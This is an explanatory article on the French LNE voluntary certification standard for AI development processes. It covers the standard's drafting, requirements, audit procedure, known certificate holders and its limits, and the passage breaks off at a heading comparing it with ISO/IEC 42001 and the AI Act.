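# The LNE certification standard for AI processes (France, 2021)

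## What LNE is and how the standard was made

The LNE certification standard for AI is a voluntary French standard for organisations that build products with machine learning. The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public laboratory for measurement and testing, published it in the summer of 2021 as the *Référentiel de certification de processus pour l'IA* and audits applicants against it. Organisations that pass are certified for how they design, develop, evaluate and maintain their AI, but their products are not certified. A buyer can take the certificate as evidence that a supplier works carefully, but it gives no direct information about how well a particular system performs.

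The standard covers what LNE calls an AI functionality, the part of a product that performs a task by machine learning. In a security camera, for example, that would be the component that recognises people, not the lens or casing. The standard also covers systems that combine machine learning with rules written by experts.

### The laboratory

LNE began in 1901 as the Laboratoire national d'essais, which supplied industry with measurements and tests. It was part of the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, a state institution for technical education in Paris. A law of January 1978 made LNE a public industrial and commercial body under the ministry for industry, and added consumer safety and product certification to its work. After a decree of July 1980, it became one of the first certifiers approved by the French state. This history comes from *Inspection du Laboratoire national de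 métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (de Mercey and Pillet, 2025), an official inspection report for the economy ministry.

As its "industrial and commercial" status suggests, LNE sells services as well as doing public work. The state pays it to maintain the national measurement references and advise public authorities, while companies pay for certification, calibration, testing and training. Commercial sales made up €47.0 million of LNE's €54.8 million turnover in 2024. LNE wrote the AI standard, decides who meets it and charges for the assessment. Certifiers often run their own schemes this way, but it gives LNE an interest in finding customers. De Mercey and Pillet note that LNE can raise prices more easily in certification than in testing, where competition is strong. They also note that the state's 2025–2029 performance contract with LNE has a new indicator for the number of certificates LNE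 issues against its own standards.

LNE has evaluated AI systems since 2008, when public authorities asked it to start for reasons of national sovereignty. In a 2021 interview with the French AI magazine ActuIA, Guillaume Avrin, then head of LNE's AI evaluation department, said his department had some fifteen engineers and PhDs who specialised in AI. They tested translation and transcription software, image recognition, and many kinds of robots. He put the total at more than 950 evaluations. The latest dated count, from 10 February 2025, is more than 1,500 (LNE, 2025). LNE updates these counts only roughly, and its March 2024 sales leaflet, *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, still gave "more than 950". The leaflet also mentions over 400 certification audits a year across all fields, including software quality and information security, so LNE came to AI certification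 with experience in both evaluating AI and auditing for certification.

LNE is also part of INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government inaugurated on 31 January 2025. INESIA has no legal personality of its own and joins four existing bodies: LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, and PEReN, a state unit with expertise in digital regulation. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise steer it. Its tasks are to evaluate the performance and reliability of AI models, analyse risks to national security and support regulation. Early in 2025, according to de Mercey and Pillet, LNE was still waiting for the two steering bodies to give it a roadmap. The same inspectors found that LNE's AI research was active, with 19 study contracts worth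 €1.15 million in 2024, but that its commercial AI business was weak. LNE acknowledged that the commercial demand had not arrived.

### Why the process and not the product

Certification is an attestation by a third party, someone other than the seller and the buyer, that a thing meets set requirements. For AI, that thing can be of several kinds. Delaborde, in *AI Processes Certification*, a 2023 presentation by the head of LNE's department for AI evaluation and cybersecurity, distinguishes three:

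- **Process certification** attests that an organisation built the AI functionality properly, through control of how it trains, evaluates and maintains the system.
- **Product certification** attests that the functionality behaves as it should, which someone has to establish by testing it.
- **People certification** attests that those who develop or use AI are competent to do so.

LNE chose to certify processes rather than products. In one line on a slide, Delaborde lists sector differences, the cost of testing and the state of test methods as limitations that product certification still has to overcome. Avrin explained what these limitations mean for a tester in an interview with ActuIA two years earlier.

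The designers of a conventional machine define its job in advance, and a laboratory can measure the machine against that definition. An AI system is useful because it adapts, so the tester must first work out the range of conditions it will meet: weather, light, temperature and whatever else affects performance. Testing every combination is impossible, so the tester samples them finely enough to rule out aberrant reactions and uses simulation for scenarios that could end in an accident. Simulation simplifies reality, so every test programme is a compromise between completeness and realism. Avrin compared it to a driving test. A person passes in thirty minutes, while an autonomous vehicle has to cover several thousand kilometres before approval, and it is hard to decide how large the test environment needs to be.

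Independent test data can also be hard to obtain. An evaluator can build a reference set for everyday objects such as road signs without the developer's help, but for a rare disease the developer may hold almost all the existing data. The evaluator then has to ask the developer for cases kept out of training, and alter them with noise or other disturbances to see whether the system has merely memorised its examples. Avrin said that evaluators also lacked the reference points and tools to assess objectively whether an AI's decisions were explainable or ethical.

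A process standard avoids much of this difficulty. An auditor can check whether a hospital supplier or a robot maker kept its test data apart from its training data without first agreeing on what error rate would be acceptable in either trade. LNE can therefore offer one standard for every sector. On its web page about the scheme, *Certification of processes for AI*, LNE explains that the standard sets no requirements for AI functionalities themselves, because such requirements would depend on how the functionalities are used.

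Delaborde also argues from precedent that certification of management systems, the CE marking of medical devices, and aerospace all build trust through control of processes. Management system certification is a close parallel. Medical devices and aerospace are looser ones, since their regulators also want evidence about the product. Avrin's remarks also point to the need for such evidence. He told ActuIA that confidence in a system whose inner workings nobody can interpret "depends directly on the results of evaluations conducted on representative test data". An auditor of processes checks that the supplier carries out such evaluations competently, which gives less assurance than LNE carrying them out itself.

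LNE also continued to test products. It opened a simulation platform for AI systems in 2023 and a second platform, LE.IA Immersion, which surrounds a robot with a projected virtual environment, in May 2024. LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2024* describes a planned third platform for physical trials. In 2021, LNE could offer the process certificate across all sectors, while the methods and equipment for broader product testing were still in development.

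### The drafting

The political prompt came from a report on AI that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, presented to the French government on 28 March 2018. According to ActuIA, it proposed widening LNE's responsibilities and recognising LNE as the competent authority for evaluating AI. In 2019, state inspectors asked LNE to apply Villani's recommendations and to develop its AI research and its AI business at the same time. A certificate that companies would pay for fitted that request well.

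LNE then set up a working group to write the standard. ActuIA dates this to October 2020, while the timeline in Delaborde's slides begins on 4 September 2020. Both could be right if LNE launched the project in September and the group started work in October.

The group had 13 members, and ActuIA named eleven organisations that had joined LNE in it:

- large companies: Orange (telecommunications), Schneider Electric (electrical equipment), Thales (defence and electronics) and the consultancy Capgemini;
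- smaller firms: Axionable (AI consulting), Arcure (cameras that detect pedestrians near industrial vehicles), Scortex (automated visual inspection) and Kickmaker (product engineering);
- shared bodies: the rail research institute Railenium, the robotics centre Proxinnov, and Tosit, an association of large users of open-source software, which sent a representative from the digital arm of the SNCF railway group.

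Avrin's list, also from 2021, adds the tyre maker Michelin. Michelin and LNE itself would bring the total to thirteen.

LNE calls this group representative of the AI community, with developers, evaluators and end users. It includes large and small firms, and both buyers and sellers of AI, but the "end users" are companies that use algorithms. None of the named members represents consumers, patients or job applicants, whom AI systems may be used to assess. Several members were also likely candidates for the certificate they were helping to define, and one of them, Axionable, was the first to receive it.

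The group settled the scope, the criteria and the certification procedure over seven meetings. LNE then put an experimental version online and invited companies, institutions and AI specialists to comment through a form until 21 May 2021. The consultation probably opened on 26 April, a date on Delaborde's timeline that fits the consultation better than any other step. If so, outsiders had less than four weeks to comment on a text the members had worked on for more than half a year. LNE also tested the scheme with mock audits, which Delaborde calls proofs of concept.

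The official version followed that summer. In the spring, ActuIA had reported that LNE planned to publish it at the end of June and that audits could begin at once. Delaborde's timeline also puts publication at the end of June, but it puts the first audits in September 2021. ActuIA's later coverage puts the launch of the scheme in July. These small differences may only reflect the gap between finishing the text and launching the scheme.

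### A voluntary scheme that sets results

While the group was still at work, ActuIA asked Avrin whether AI certification should be mandatory, even for systems that are not "critical" but can still do harm, such as recruitment algorithms. It also asked whether the cost of testing would hold back innovation and new start-ups.

On the first point, he said that users need guarantees and objective grounds for choosing among the many AI products coming onto the market, and that certification provides these because everyone shares the same reference and an independent body does the assessing. LNE had therefore decided to build a voluntary scheme as "a first step" that would let developers acquire good practices and prove that they had them. He left open whether a compulsory second step should follow.

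Avrin thought that supply had driven AI until then, with laboratories and companies producing systems because they could. Commercial success would need demand, and buyers hesitate over systems whose quality they cannot judge. Certification was meant to bring suppliers and buyers together. Thomas Grenon, LNE's director general, similarly told ActuIA when he handed over the first certificate that certification helps people recognise an emerging technology as safe. The reasoning is plausible, but because the scheme is voluntary, it depends on buyers choosing to care about the certificate.

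Avrin answered concerns about cost by saying that the certificate would be a competitive advantage rather than a hindrance. He based this on the working group's decision to write requirements as results to reach rather than means to use. For example, a model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. A standard based on means might prescribe a particular technique to prevent this, whereas the LNE standard requires developers to keep overfitting under control and justify how they do so. A start-up with an unusual method can therefore still qualify, and the standard does not go out of date each time the field changes its tools. The required results concern good engineering practice rather than the finished product's scores, because requiring scores would have brought back the problems of product certification.

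Letting developers choose their own techniques is a good answer to the worry about innovation, but a weaker one to the worry about money. It does not make an audit cheaper, and it may add to the paperwork, because a developer who follows no prescribed method has to explain the one it chose. Delaborde lists documentation and justification among the scheme's requirements, and these are a heavier burden for a firm of ten people than for Thales. Avrin said the price "should be quite reasonable" given what was at stake, but gave no figure.

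### Has LNE revised it?

There is no sign that LNE has revised the standard since 2021. The "v2" in Delaborde's timeline is the official 2021 text, and v1 was the draft for public comment. LNE's leaflet of March 2024 presents the same scheme and mentions no new version, and neither did its web page in August 2026. The certificate remains on sale. In 2026, AgrifoodTEF, an EU-backed network of test facilities for AI in farming and food, still listed it among its services in *Certification of AI processes by LNE*. The standard dates from the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, but its requirements name no techniques, so LNE can still apply it to systems that its drafters had not seen.

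## What the standard requires and how the audit works

An organisation in any sector can apply for the certificate if it develops, supplies or integrates machine learning. The scheme does not cover programs made only of rules written by experts.

Applicants choose what their certificate covers. According to *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, each applicant has to describe the processes it wants LNE to certify, the sites where it applies them and the staff who carry them out. An applicant may leave out a requirement it thinks does not fit its work, but must justify the exclusion. Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa wrote the paper for PRISSMA, a French project on the safety of autonomous vehicles that ran from 2021 to 2024, and Barbosa works for LNE. A buyer should read the scope of a certificate as well as the name on it, because a certificate for one team in a large group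 is not evidence that other teams meet the standard.

### The four processes

The standard divides the work into four processes, each of which takes up what the previous one produced.

| Process | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The customer's need | Functional specifications and a preliminary risk analysis |
| Development | The specifications | A version of the AI functionality ready for evaluation |
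| Evaluation | The specifications, test data and a prototype | Protocol, metrics and results; a validated functionality; a final risk analysis; user documentation |
| Maintenance | The deployed functionality and feedback from users | A functionality that still meets its specifications |

During **design**, the supplier turns the customer's need into specifications for the AI functionality. It agrees acceptance criteria with the customer, such as the share of defects that a detector must find. Before it has a result to evaluate, it also records its design assumptions and how it plans to do the evaluation.

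The preliminary risk analysis is also part of the design process. The supplier works out how the functionality could fail and what would follow, whether in cost, safety, security or discrimination. Hussain and colleagues report that the analysis must allow for wrong data from faulty sensors, formatting errors, software bugs and cyberattacks, and must cover both the components and the interfaces between them. The supplier uses it to decide which groups of cases to test separately and whether the testers need to be independent of the developers. Because later requirements refer back to this analysis, a supplier that overlooks a risk here can meet all of them and still leave that risk unaddressed.

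**Development** covers data and training. According to Delaborde, the training set and the test set should both represent the conditions of use, contain no duplicates, be well annotated and have a traceable origin. The supplier also has to find and deal with missing or wrong entries and keep the two sets independent. During training, it must control overfitting and underfitting (learning too little to do well even on the training examples). It archives its models and development tools so that someone can later establish which version gave which result. It also documents the model's architecture and source code, its operating domain (the conditions it is designed for) and the uses for which it is unsuitable.

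**Evaluation** has the longest list of requirements. The supplier writes a protocol and justifies each metric. For a road-defect detector, the share of defects found must be reported alongside a measure of false alarms, because a detector that flagged every metre of road would find all the defects but be useless. The supplier then identifies the factors that influence performance, divides the cases into subgroups and reports a result for each. Robustness tests cover normal conditions, degraded conditions such as a sensor returning extreme values, and stress tests or deliberate attacks on the model.

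Repeated measurements must agree within limits the supplier set during design, and the supplier must tell the customer about any results it could not reproduce. It must also test the functionality with different kinds of user and in real conditions, where performance must stay within a set margin of the controlled test results. Evaluation ends with a final risk analysis, which covers what development and testing revealed about behaviour at or beyond the edge of the operating domain. The supplier then tells the customer about the remaining risks.

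According to Delaborde's summary, the standard requires separate development and evaluation roles. Hussain and colleagues describe a less strict rule, under which the supplier must separate the teams only when its preliminary risk analysis calls for it. Under that rule, a five-person start-up with a low-risk product may not need separate teams, but the supplier also gets to decide whether its developers should evaluate their own work.

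**Maintenance** keeps the functionality within its specifications after deployment. The supplier has to control any learning the model continues to do, keep users informed and collect their feedback. LNE notes on its web page that AI systems can lose performance over their lifetime. Monitoring them in use also matters because, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), testing before deployment can catch some classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave in complex surroundings. A supplier would learn during maintenance of failures that its testers did not anticipate, but Delaborde gives this stage only two lines on her slides, compared with eight for evaluation.

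Some requirements apply to all four processes. The supplier must document each process's inputs and outputs, provide the resources to run it, and evaluate it. The supplier must also plan actions to address the risks of using the functionality and check afterwards whether they worked.

The standard sets no pass mark. The supplier and its customer choose the target, and the auditor checks that they chose one and that the supplier measured performance against it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that international standards on software testing and machine-learning evaluation also put procedural guidance ahead of advice on acceptable performance.

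### The product sheet

Most of this paperwork stays with the supplier. For buyers, the scheme has a product sheet, which Delaborde presents as the information they need for an informed choice. It covers:

- the intended use;
- the operating domain and its limits;
- performance;
- how the buyer can integrate the functionality, including whether it is open source and what processing it needs;
- maintenance, and how developer and customer will communicate;
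- the risk analysis.

The sheet comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, because it describes the product. However, the supplier provides its performance figures, and LNE does not repeat the measurements.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how the requirements fit together. A company sells a camera system that finds defects in road surfaces, and its customer requires it to find at least 90% of them. The system finds 94% of defects on dry roads and 71% on wet ones. Only 5% of the defects in the company's test set are on wet roads, but in the customer's region the figure is 20%. For 2,000 defects, the results are:

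| | Found on dry roads | Found on wet roads | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 5% wet | 1,786 of 1,900 | 71 of 100 | 1,857 of 2,000 (92.9%) |
| Real use, 20% wet | 1,504 of 1,600 | 284 of 400 | 1,788 of 2,000 (89.4%) |

The same detector can pass the test and still find too few defects in use. It finds 94 − 23*w* per cent of defects, where *w* is the fraction that lie on wet roads, so its detection rate falls below 90% when *w* exceeds 4/23, or about 17%.

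Several of the standard's requirements should expose the error, and each leaves documents for an auditor to ask for:

- **Specifications and acceptance criteria.** These should settle whether the 90% applies to a whole year's roads or to each kind of weather, and how much rain to expect.
- **Records of the test data.** A breakdown by road condition, set beside the customer's own figures, would show that the test set is not representative.
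- **Evaluation protocol and subgroup results.** If the company treated wet roads as a subgroup, the 71% appears here.
- **Report on tests in real conditions.** This should give the drop from 92.9% to 89.4%, provided the company tested in the rain as well as in July.
- **Final risk analysis and product sheet.** Both should warn the customer about wet roads.
- **Customer feedback.** If everything else failed, complaints about missed defects should reach the maintenance team.

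The subgroup result is the most reliable of these safeguards. Even with only 100 wet-road defects in the test set, and so a statistical margin of error of about nine points either way, the wet-road score is far below 90%. The test in real conditions is weaker than it looks. If the company had set its permitted margin at five points, a drop of 3.5 points would be within it, and only the comparison with the customer's 90% would reveal the failure.

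All of this depends on someone having thought of rain. If the specifications and the preliminary risk analysis never mention it, the company may have no wet-road subgroup at all. An auditor who knows about cameras and roads would ask why, but one who knows only the standard might not. Since the auditor does not run the detector, the audit could at most find that the analysis is missing, and the 71% figure would still be unknown.

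### The audit

An applicant asks LNE for a quote and submits its technical documentation, which LNE reviews before sending auditors to the site. LNE does not adapt the procedure to individual clients, according to AgrifoodTEF.

According to Hussain and colleagues, auditors on site interview the people who do the work, examine evidence from the company's own project-management and development tools, and challenge its methods. In the road example, an auditor could check whether the team chose its metrics after seeing the scores by comparing the date it finalized its evaluation protocol with the date of the first results.

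When practice departs from a requirement, the auditors record a non-conformity. In Delaborde's outline, an application can go ahead if the auditors find no non-conformities or only minor ones. LNE then judges whether the applicant's corrective action is relevant and what follow-up each non-conformity needs, and a dedicated committee makes the final decision. Delaborde does not define which non-conformities count as minor. If LNE counted missing wet-road results as minor, the company could get its certificate by promising to produce them later.

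LNE's rules for certifying management systems, such as those for information security, give some idea of its usual practice, though they may not apply to AI processes. Under its *Conditions générales de certification applicables aux évaluations de système de management*, a company has 15 working days from the end of an audit to return its completed non-conformity forms. It may object to a proposed auditor within ten days if it gives a reason, and it must accept unannounced audits.

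A certified organisation has follow-up audits at 12 and 24 months and a renewal audit at three years. Yearly audits suit a process that changes slowly, but an AI team may retrain its model many times between visits or launch a product that no auditor has seen. For most of the year, the certificate therefore relies on the supplier's own maintenance process. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* argues for audits that continue throughout development and deployment, and annual audits only partly meet that goal.

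### Can a sound process produce a poor system?

A supplier can meet the standard and still produce a poor AI system. The customer may have accepted a low target, the task may be too hard for current methods, or the risk analysis may have overlooked an assumption on which every later step depended.

LNE replies that control of the process is grounds for trusting its output, as with medical devices and aerospace. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC give this some support in their guidance on process certification, *Évaluation de la conformité* (2019). They write that certifiers sometimes certify the process when certifying its output is unfeasible or too expensive, which was LNE's position in 2021. But they add that the process certificate is then the only indicator of the output's quality.

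The guidance also says a certified process should be reproducible and its output consistent. One of its examples is welding, where the same metal and settings give nearly the same weld, so an inspector who has checked the process knows a good deal about the next weld. Machine-learning projects vary much more in their data, tasks and surroundings, so a supplier's success with security cameras is weaker evidence about its road-defect detector. The guidance lets certifiers use tests and measurements as well as audits. LNE could have added spot checks of finished systems without turning its scheme into product certification.

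Hussain and colleagues rank ways of checking a requirement by how much confidence they give. Self-declaration gives none. A review of documents gives little, because a company can easily write documents for the assessor and never use them. An audit gives medium to high confidence, depending on its length and the auditors' skill, and testing by the assessor gives the most. LNE checks every requirement of its AI standard by audit, the second-highest level in this ranking, which an LNE employee helped to write.

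*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) is a small case study that shows what testing can add. The researchers rebuilt a model that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an art installation, and assessed it with a questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The data held too little information on race and age to judge fairness. Technical tests then exposed further problems, including inconsistent performance, and the researchers concluded that documents alone could miss such faults. The study also gives LNE some support, because the model became more accurate and reliable as they worked through the certification criteria. It covers only one system, which its own developers graded, and LNE's auditors do more than read documents. Still, the gap in the face data is the same kind of fault as data with too few wet roads,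 and a requirement for results by subgroup would reveal it.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes certification in aerospace, one of LNE's precedents, as a combination of independent outside auditors, traceable processes and tests at the level where a fault would occur. A fault that arises from the whole system therefore calls for a test of the whole system. LNE provides the outside auditor and checks for traceable processes but leaves the tests to the supplier.

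Even the fuller aerospace regime can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to control software that Boeing updated and deployed without adequate review, and partly to pilots' lack of training for the errors it caused. Both were failures of process in a heavily audited industry. They also note that such accidents are rare in aerospace, so the crashes show that audits are fallible but not that they are useless.

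LNE's argument therefore supports the modest claim that a supplier that meets the standard is more likely to have looked for its system's weak points, and to have told its customers about them, than one that works without such rules. A buyer with much at stake also needs test results for the system itself. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) separates audits of process from audits of the technology and calls the two together "assurance". LNE sells the technical part separately. Its engineers test a system's performance and robustness, assess the data behind it and look for security flaws.

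### Systems built on another company's model

In 2021, a company that applied to LNE would usually have trained its own model. Many products now run on a general-purpose model that another company trained and the supplier accesses over the internet. A typical example is an insurer's chatbot, which falls within the standard's scope because it uses machine learning, but some requirements fit it better than others.

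The design requirements fit the insurer's chatbot well. The insurer can specify what the chatbot should answer, agree acceptance criteria with the department that will use it, and analyse the risks. Most of the evaluation requirements fit too, although free-text answers are harder to score than detections of road defects. The insurer can compare results for different groups of customers, try to provoke bad answers, and run a trial with real users.

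The standard's development requirements are a poor fit for this case. The insurer cannot check whether the training data were representative or well annotated, because it does not have them. It may not know whether the training data included its test questions, which undermines the independence of the test set and the check for overfitting. It cannot document the source code and network architecture of a model whose owner keeps them secret, or archive a model that runs on somebody else's servers. If the owner replaces the model, the insurer may be unable to repeat its own measurements.

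Maintenance has a similar gap, since the insurer can monitor the chatbot's answers but does not control changes to the model. It may even lose access to the model. Davis and colleagues report that Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. Its only recourse was an online form. They also observe that companies that build on such models may be held responsible for failures despite having little control over the underlying technology.

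Older industries deal with this partly by auditing suppliers, as medical device makers do for components from outside vendors. Delaborde's slides summarising the LNE standard mention customers, users, regulations and internal organisation, but no checks on the supplier of a model, though the full text may include them. A newer draft European standard on quality management, listed by the Greek standards body ELOT as *prEN 18286*, has separate clauses on the supply chain and on changes to AI systems.

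The insurer could still apply, because the LNE standard allows exclusions that the applicant justifies. It could reasonably argue that the rules on training data and training control do not apply to a company that does not train models. Excluding those rules would remove many of the checks in the development process, and the certificate would rest mainly on design, evaluation and maintenance. A buyer would need to see the list of exclusions to know this.

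## Who has been certified and what it shows

Three organisations are publicly known to have obtained the certificate: the consultancy Axionable, the DataLab of the bank Crédit Agricole, and the road builder Colas. Axionable builds AI for clients, the DataLab builds it for the rest of its banking group, and Colas sells a road-inspection service that uses AI.

### Axionable

Axionable, founded in 2016, was the first company to be certified. It had 50 employees in Paris and Montreal at the time. It sells AI services with an emphasis on sustainability to clients in sectors including banking, insurance, energy, transport and construction. According to ActuIA, LNE audited all of its processes, including the Axionable Delivery Method, its own method for running projects. A consultancy builds something different for each client, so it makes sense to certify its method.

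ActuIA describes an audit covering the stages from design to production launch, although the standard also covers maintenance. The magazine may have simplified its account, or Axionable may hand its systems over to clients at launch. Only the scope written on the certificate would show whether the audit included maintenance.

The certificate probably dates from autumn 2021. The first audits were in September of that year, according to Delaborde's timeline, and ActuIA wrote that companies had by then worked with LNE on the scheme for a year. The certificate cannot be later than February 2023, when the third holder received its own.

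Axionable said the audit had made it more efficient, reduced its risks and reassured staff, customers and partners. Its chief executive, Gwendal Bihan, called the certificate "opposable evidence", a French legal term for something a party can rely on against others. In a testimonial on LNE's page about the scheme, he says its benefits gave the company competitive advantages, but he gives no figures for contracts won or time saved.

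Axionable had also belonged to the working group that wrote the standard, so it knew the requirements months before other applicants and could argue for ones it already met. LNE needed a first customer and had to decide whether to certify a company it had worked with for most of a year.

None of this shows that LNE treated Axionable leniently. Several other members of the group were far larger, and LNE made the decision on the certificate. Standards bodies also rely on the firms concerned because those firms know the work. Axionable's certificate is still a third party's attestation, but it is weak evidence that a company with no part in the drafting could pass. The other two certificates are better evidence, since neither holder appears among the group's named members.

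LNE has an ethics committee, with an outside chair, that advises its director general on conflicts of interest. In 2019, state inspectors recommended that the committee answer to LNE's board instead. De Mercey and Pillet repeated the recommendation in 2025, because the committee still did not really report to the board and some people who attend board meetings wanted more openness. LNE's new contract with the state adds impartiality to the committee's subjects. These criticisms apply to LNE as a whole, not to Axionable's audit in particular, but a scheme needs that kind of oversight when the same body writes and applies the rules.

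### Crédit Agricole's DataLab

The DataLab designs AI systems for the other companies in the Crédit Agricole group. Much of its work is sorting documents and extracting information from them. Crédit Agricole's *The Group Datalab* reports that the DataLab has 19 staff and was the third organisation in France, and the first in its sector, to obtain the certificate.

DataLab Group says it was certified in February 2023, "after a year's work". That remark is the only public indication of what certification demands of a holder. It would be more useful to know whether the team spent the year changing how it built systems, which may have improved them, or mostly writing down what it already did, which would have improved only its records.

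DataLab says it checks data on arrival, even for experiments, and archives proof of the checks. Its modelling software compares candidate models for performance and complexity, looks for bias in the data and explains predictions. Another platform monitors models in use. These practices fit the standard well, but DataLab does not say which of them it had before it applied for certification.

The certificate covers the DataLab's work from project framing to maintenance. Crédit Agricole says all "current and future" projects now comply with the standard, but an audit cannot establish that about future projects. LNE examined the method as the staff applied it at the time, and the follow-up audits will have to check whether they keep to it.

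The DataLab's customers belong to its own group, so it needs a certificate to win contracts less than Axionable does. Crédit Agricole explains that it builds AI internally instead of buying a "black box", partly to control how projects are run and to be able to explain and audit the results. An outside certificate supports that choice, since the bank could otherwise offer only its own assurance that its method was sound.

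The DataLab has also published research on the weaknesses of the kind of model it uses. At ICDAR 2023, a conference on document analysis, its researchers reported that models for reading documents were easy to attack, but that training them on deliberately altered examples was an effective defence. In a separate study, the team tried to recover training data from LayoutLM and BROS, two models that extract information from documents, and found that perfect reconstruction was difficult but possible. This is a serious finding for a bank, whose documents may contain customers' private details.

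This research is the closest thing to test results that the three holders have made public. It shows that the team can do the robustness testing the standard requires. However, the DataLab does not present the research as a result of certification, and a team with these skills might well have done it without certification.

### Why the DataLab sought a second label

After the LNE certificate, the DataLab obtained the advanced level of the Labelia label for responsible AI, awarded by Labelia Labs. It was the fifth organisation in France to reach that level and again the first in its sector. According to DataLab Group, the label "reinforces and completes" LNE's requirements, particularly on corporate social responsibility. The team wanted to align its choice of projects and the way it carried them out with the bank's social commitments.

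The LNE standard offers the least guidance on which projects to choose. Its design process starts from a customer's need, and the published summaries include no requirement to ask whether the project is worth doing. Suppose a bank wanted a model to find the customers most likely to accept an expensive loan. The team could specify the model carefully, test it on representative data, document its limits and satisfy an LNE auditor without considering whether the bank should be looking for those customers, which someone concerned with social responsibility would ask first.

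LNE tells suppliers in its sales leaflet that certification shows they meet their customers' requirements, including those on ethics. That can be true when a customer has written its ethical requirements into the specifications, but the DataLab evidently wanted something broader.

### Colas and the "certified solution"

Colas sells Infracare to municipalities and private road owners. A vehicle-mounted GoPro camera films the road, and AI detects cracks, potholes and subsidence in the images. Customers see the results on a digital platform and use them to prioritize repairs and compare maintenance plans, according to Colas' *Innovating for cohesive, sustainable road infrastructure management*.

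In a testimonial on LNE's page, Sébastien Denaës, head of the equipment, methods and data science department at Colas's research centre, says that certifying "notre solution Infracare" ("our Infracare solution") allowed Colas to reassure potential customers and show them its expertise. Taken literally, his wording describes a product certificate, which the scheme does not offer.

Most likely, Colas asked LNE to certify the processes behind Infracare and Denaës used a shorthand. With the scope limited to the team that builds Infracare, it would be accurate to say "LNE has certified how we develop Infracare."

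LNE would have checked whether Colas properly measured how many potholes Infracare finds, but a town's roads department that hears Infracare is certified may assume that LNE measured this itself. The town would still need to ask Colas for the results, because Colas's description of Infracare gives none. The description does not mention the LNE certificate either. This is odd, since the certificate is meant to reassure potential customers, but Colas may present it in tenders or sales meetings.

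LNE adds to the confusion by printing the quotation without comment. It goes further in its listing with AgrifoodTEF, where it names guaranteeing the performance of algorithms as one of the needs the certificate meets, although no process audit can guarantee this.

### How many holders there are

No source gives the total number of certified organisations. LNE's page has testimonials from the three organisations but no register with dates, scopes and current status. A buyer therefore has to ask the supplier for the certificate, and has no public way to check whether LNE has since suspended or withdrawn it.

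If the DataLab was the third organisation certified, as it says, LNE had certified at least three by February 2023. Colas could be the second, but neither Colas nor LNE says when Colas was certified. If it was certified after the DataLab, the second holder is unknown and at least four organisations have held the certificate.

Renewals are just as hard to trace. Certificates come up for renewal after three years, so the DataLab's was due around February 2026 and Axionable's earlier, probably in autumn 2024. Neither company appears to have announced that it renewed its certificate or let it lapse. Crédit Agricole's page was still online in 2026, but it refers to the "future" AI Act, so the text must predate the Act's adoption in 2024. LNE still displays all three testimonials, but these can stay up after a certificate expires.

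The number of certificates may be small, judging by LNE's activity report for 2024. LNE reports four new clients for its certification of cloud providers' data protection and 600 carbon assessments of solar panels by a subsidiary, up from 440 the year before. In the chapter on AI, it gives neither the number of process certificates nor the names of holders. LNE would probably have mentioned a large number of applicants, since it publicises its successes in other areas, but the omission could also be an editorial choice.

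LNE also acknowledged to the inspectors that commercial demand was weak, which supports the same conclusion. De Mercey and Pillet explain that public contracts ended in 2024 and LNE could not replace them. They also found that the AI Act had left companies, especially smaller ones, uncertain about what they would need. Their remarks cover all of LNE's commercial AI work, including testing, so they do not show how well the certificate alone has sold.

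A small number of holders also weakens one of the scheme's main selling points. LNE's leaflet presents the certificate as a way to compare suppliers on objective criteria rather than with checklists that depend on personal judgement. This works only if some of the suppliers a buyer is considering hold the certificate. If almost none do, the buyer learns little from its absence, because a good supplier may never have applied.

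### Evidence of benefits

The evidence of the scheme's benefits comes from certificate holders and LNE, who all have reasons to speak well of it. The holders paid for the certificate and use it to promote themselves, and LNE sells it. LNE also chose which customers to quote. The evidence includes nothing from applicants that failed, gave up or decided not to renew, who would be best placed to describe the scheme's faults.

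The testimonials still have some value, because Colas is in a good position to know whether the certificate reassured potential customers, and Axionable whether the audit made its work more efficient. But neither statement includes the size of the effect or covers how well the resulting systems perform. Matthieu Capron and Aymen Shabou of the DataLab come closest to addressing performance when they write on LNE's page that their certified method lets them create trustworthy AI, but they don't compare these systems with the ones they built before.

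No study appears to have examined whether certified organisations build better AI systems. The nearest evidence is the case study by Autischer and colleagues, which involved no LNE audit.

A proper study would have to compare certified suppliers with uncertified ones of similar size, experience and sector. For each supplier, researchers could measure the gap between the performance promised to the customer and the performance an independent tester found in use. This would be a better measure than raw accuracy, because finding potholes and reading bank documents are different tasks. Researchers could also count the serious faults that appeared after delivery and check how many the supplier had warned about. A sound process should improve these results whatever the task.

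Even if certified suppliers were clearly better than others, that could be because certification improves suppliers or because better suppliers are more likely to apply. A buyer might not mind which is true, since the certificate would point to a good supplier either way. But it matters to a government deciding whether to promote or require certification, because pushing weak suppliers through an audit helps only if the audit improves them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing suppliers before and after certification, or by randomly choosing which willing applicants to certify first.

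There are far too few known holders to test whether certified suppliers keep their performance promises more often than uncertified ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of uncertified suppliers miss their promised performance and that certification halves the figure to 20%. A study that tested one system from each supplier would need about 80 certified and 80 uncertified suppliers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If three certified suppliers all kept their promises, that would be weak evidence, because three uncertified ones would all do so about 22% of the time (0.6³).

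A smaller study could still be useful. For example, the DataLab could have an outside laboratory retest systems it delivered before and after February 2023 and publish both sets of results. Its tools and staff will also have changed, so any improvement could not be attributed entirely to certification. But unlike the testimonials, the results would be about the systems themselves.

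## How it compares with ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act

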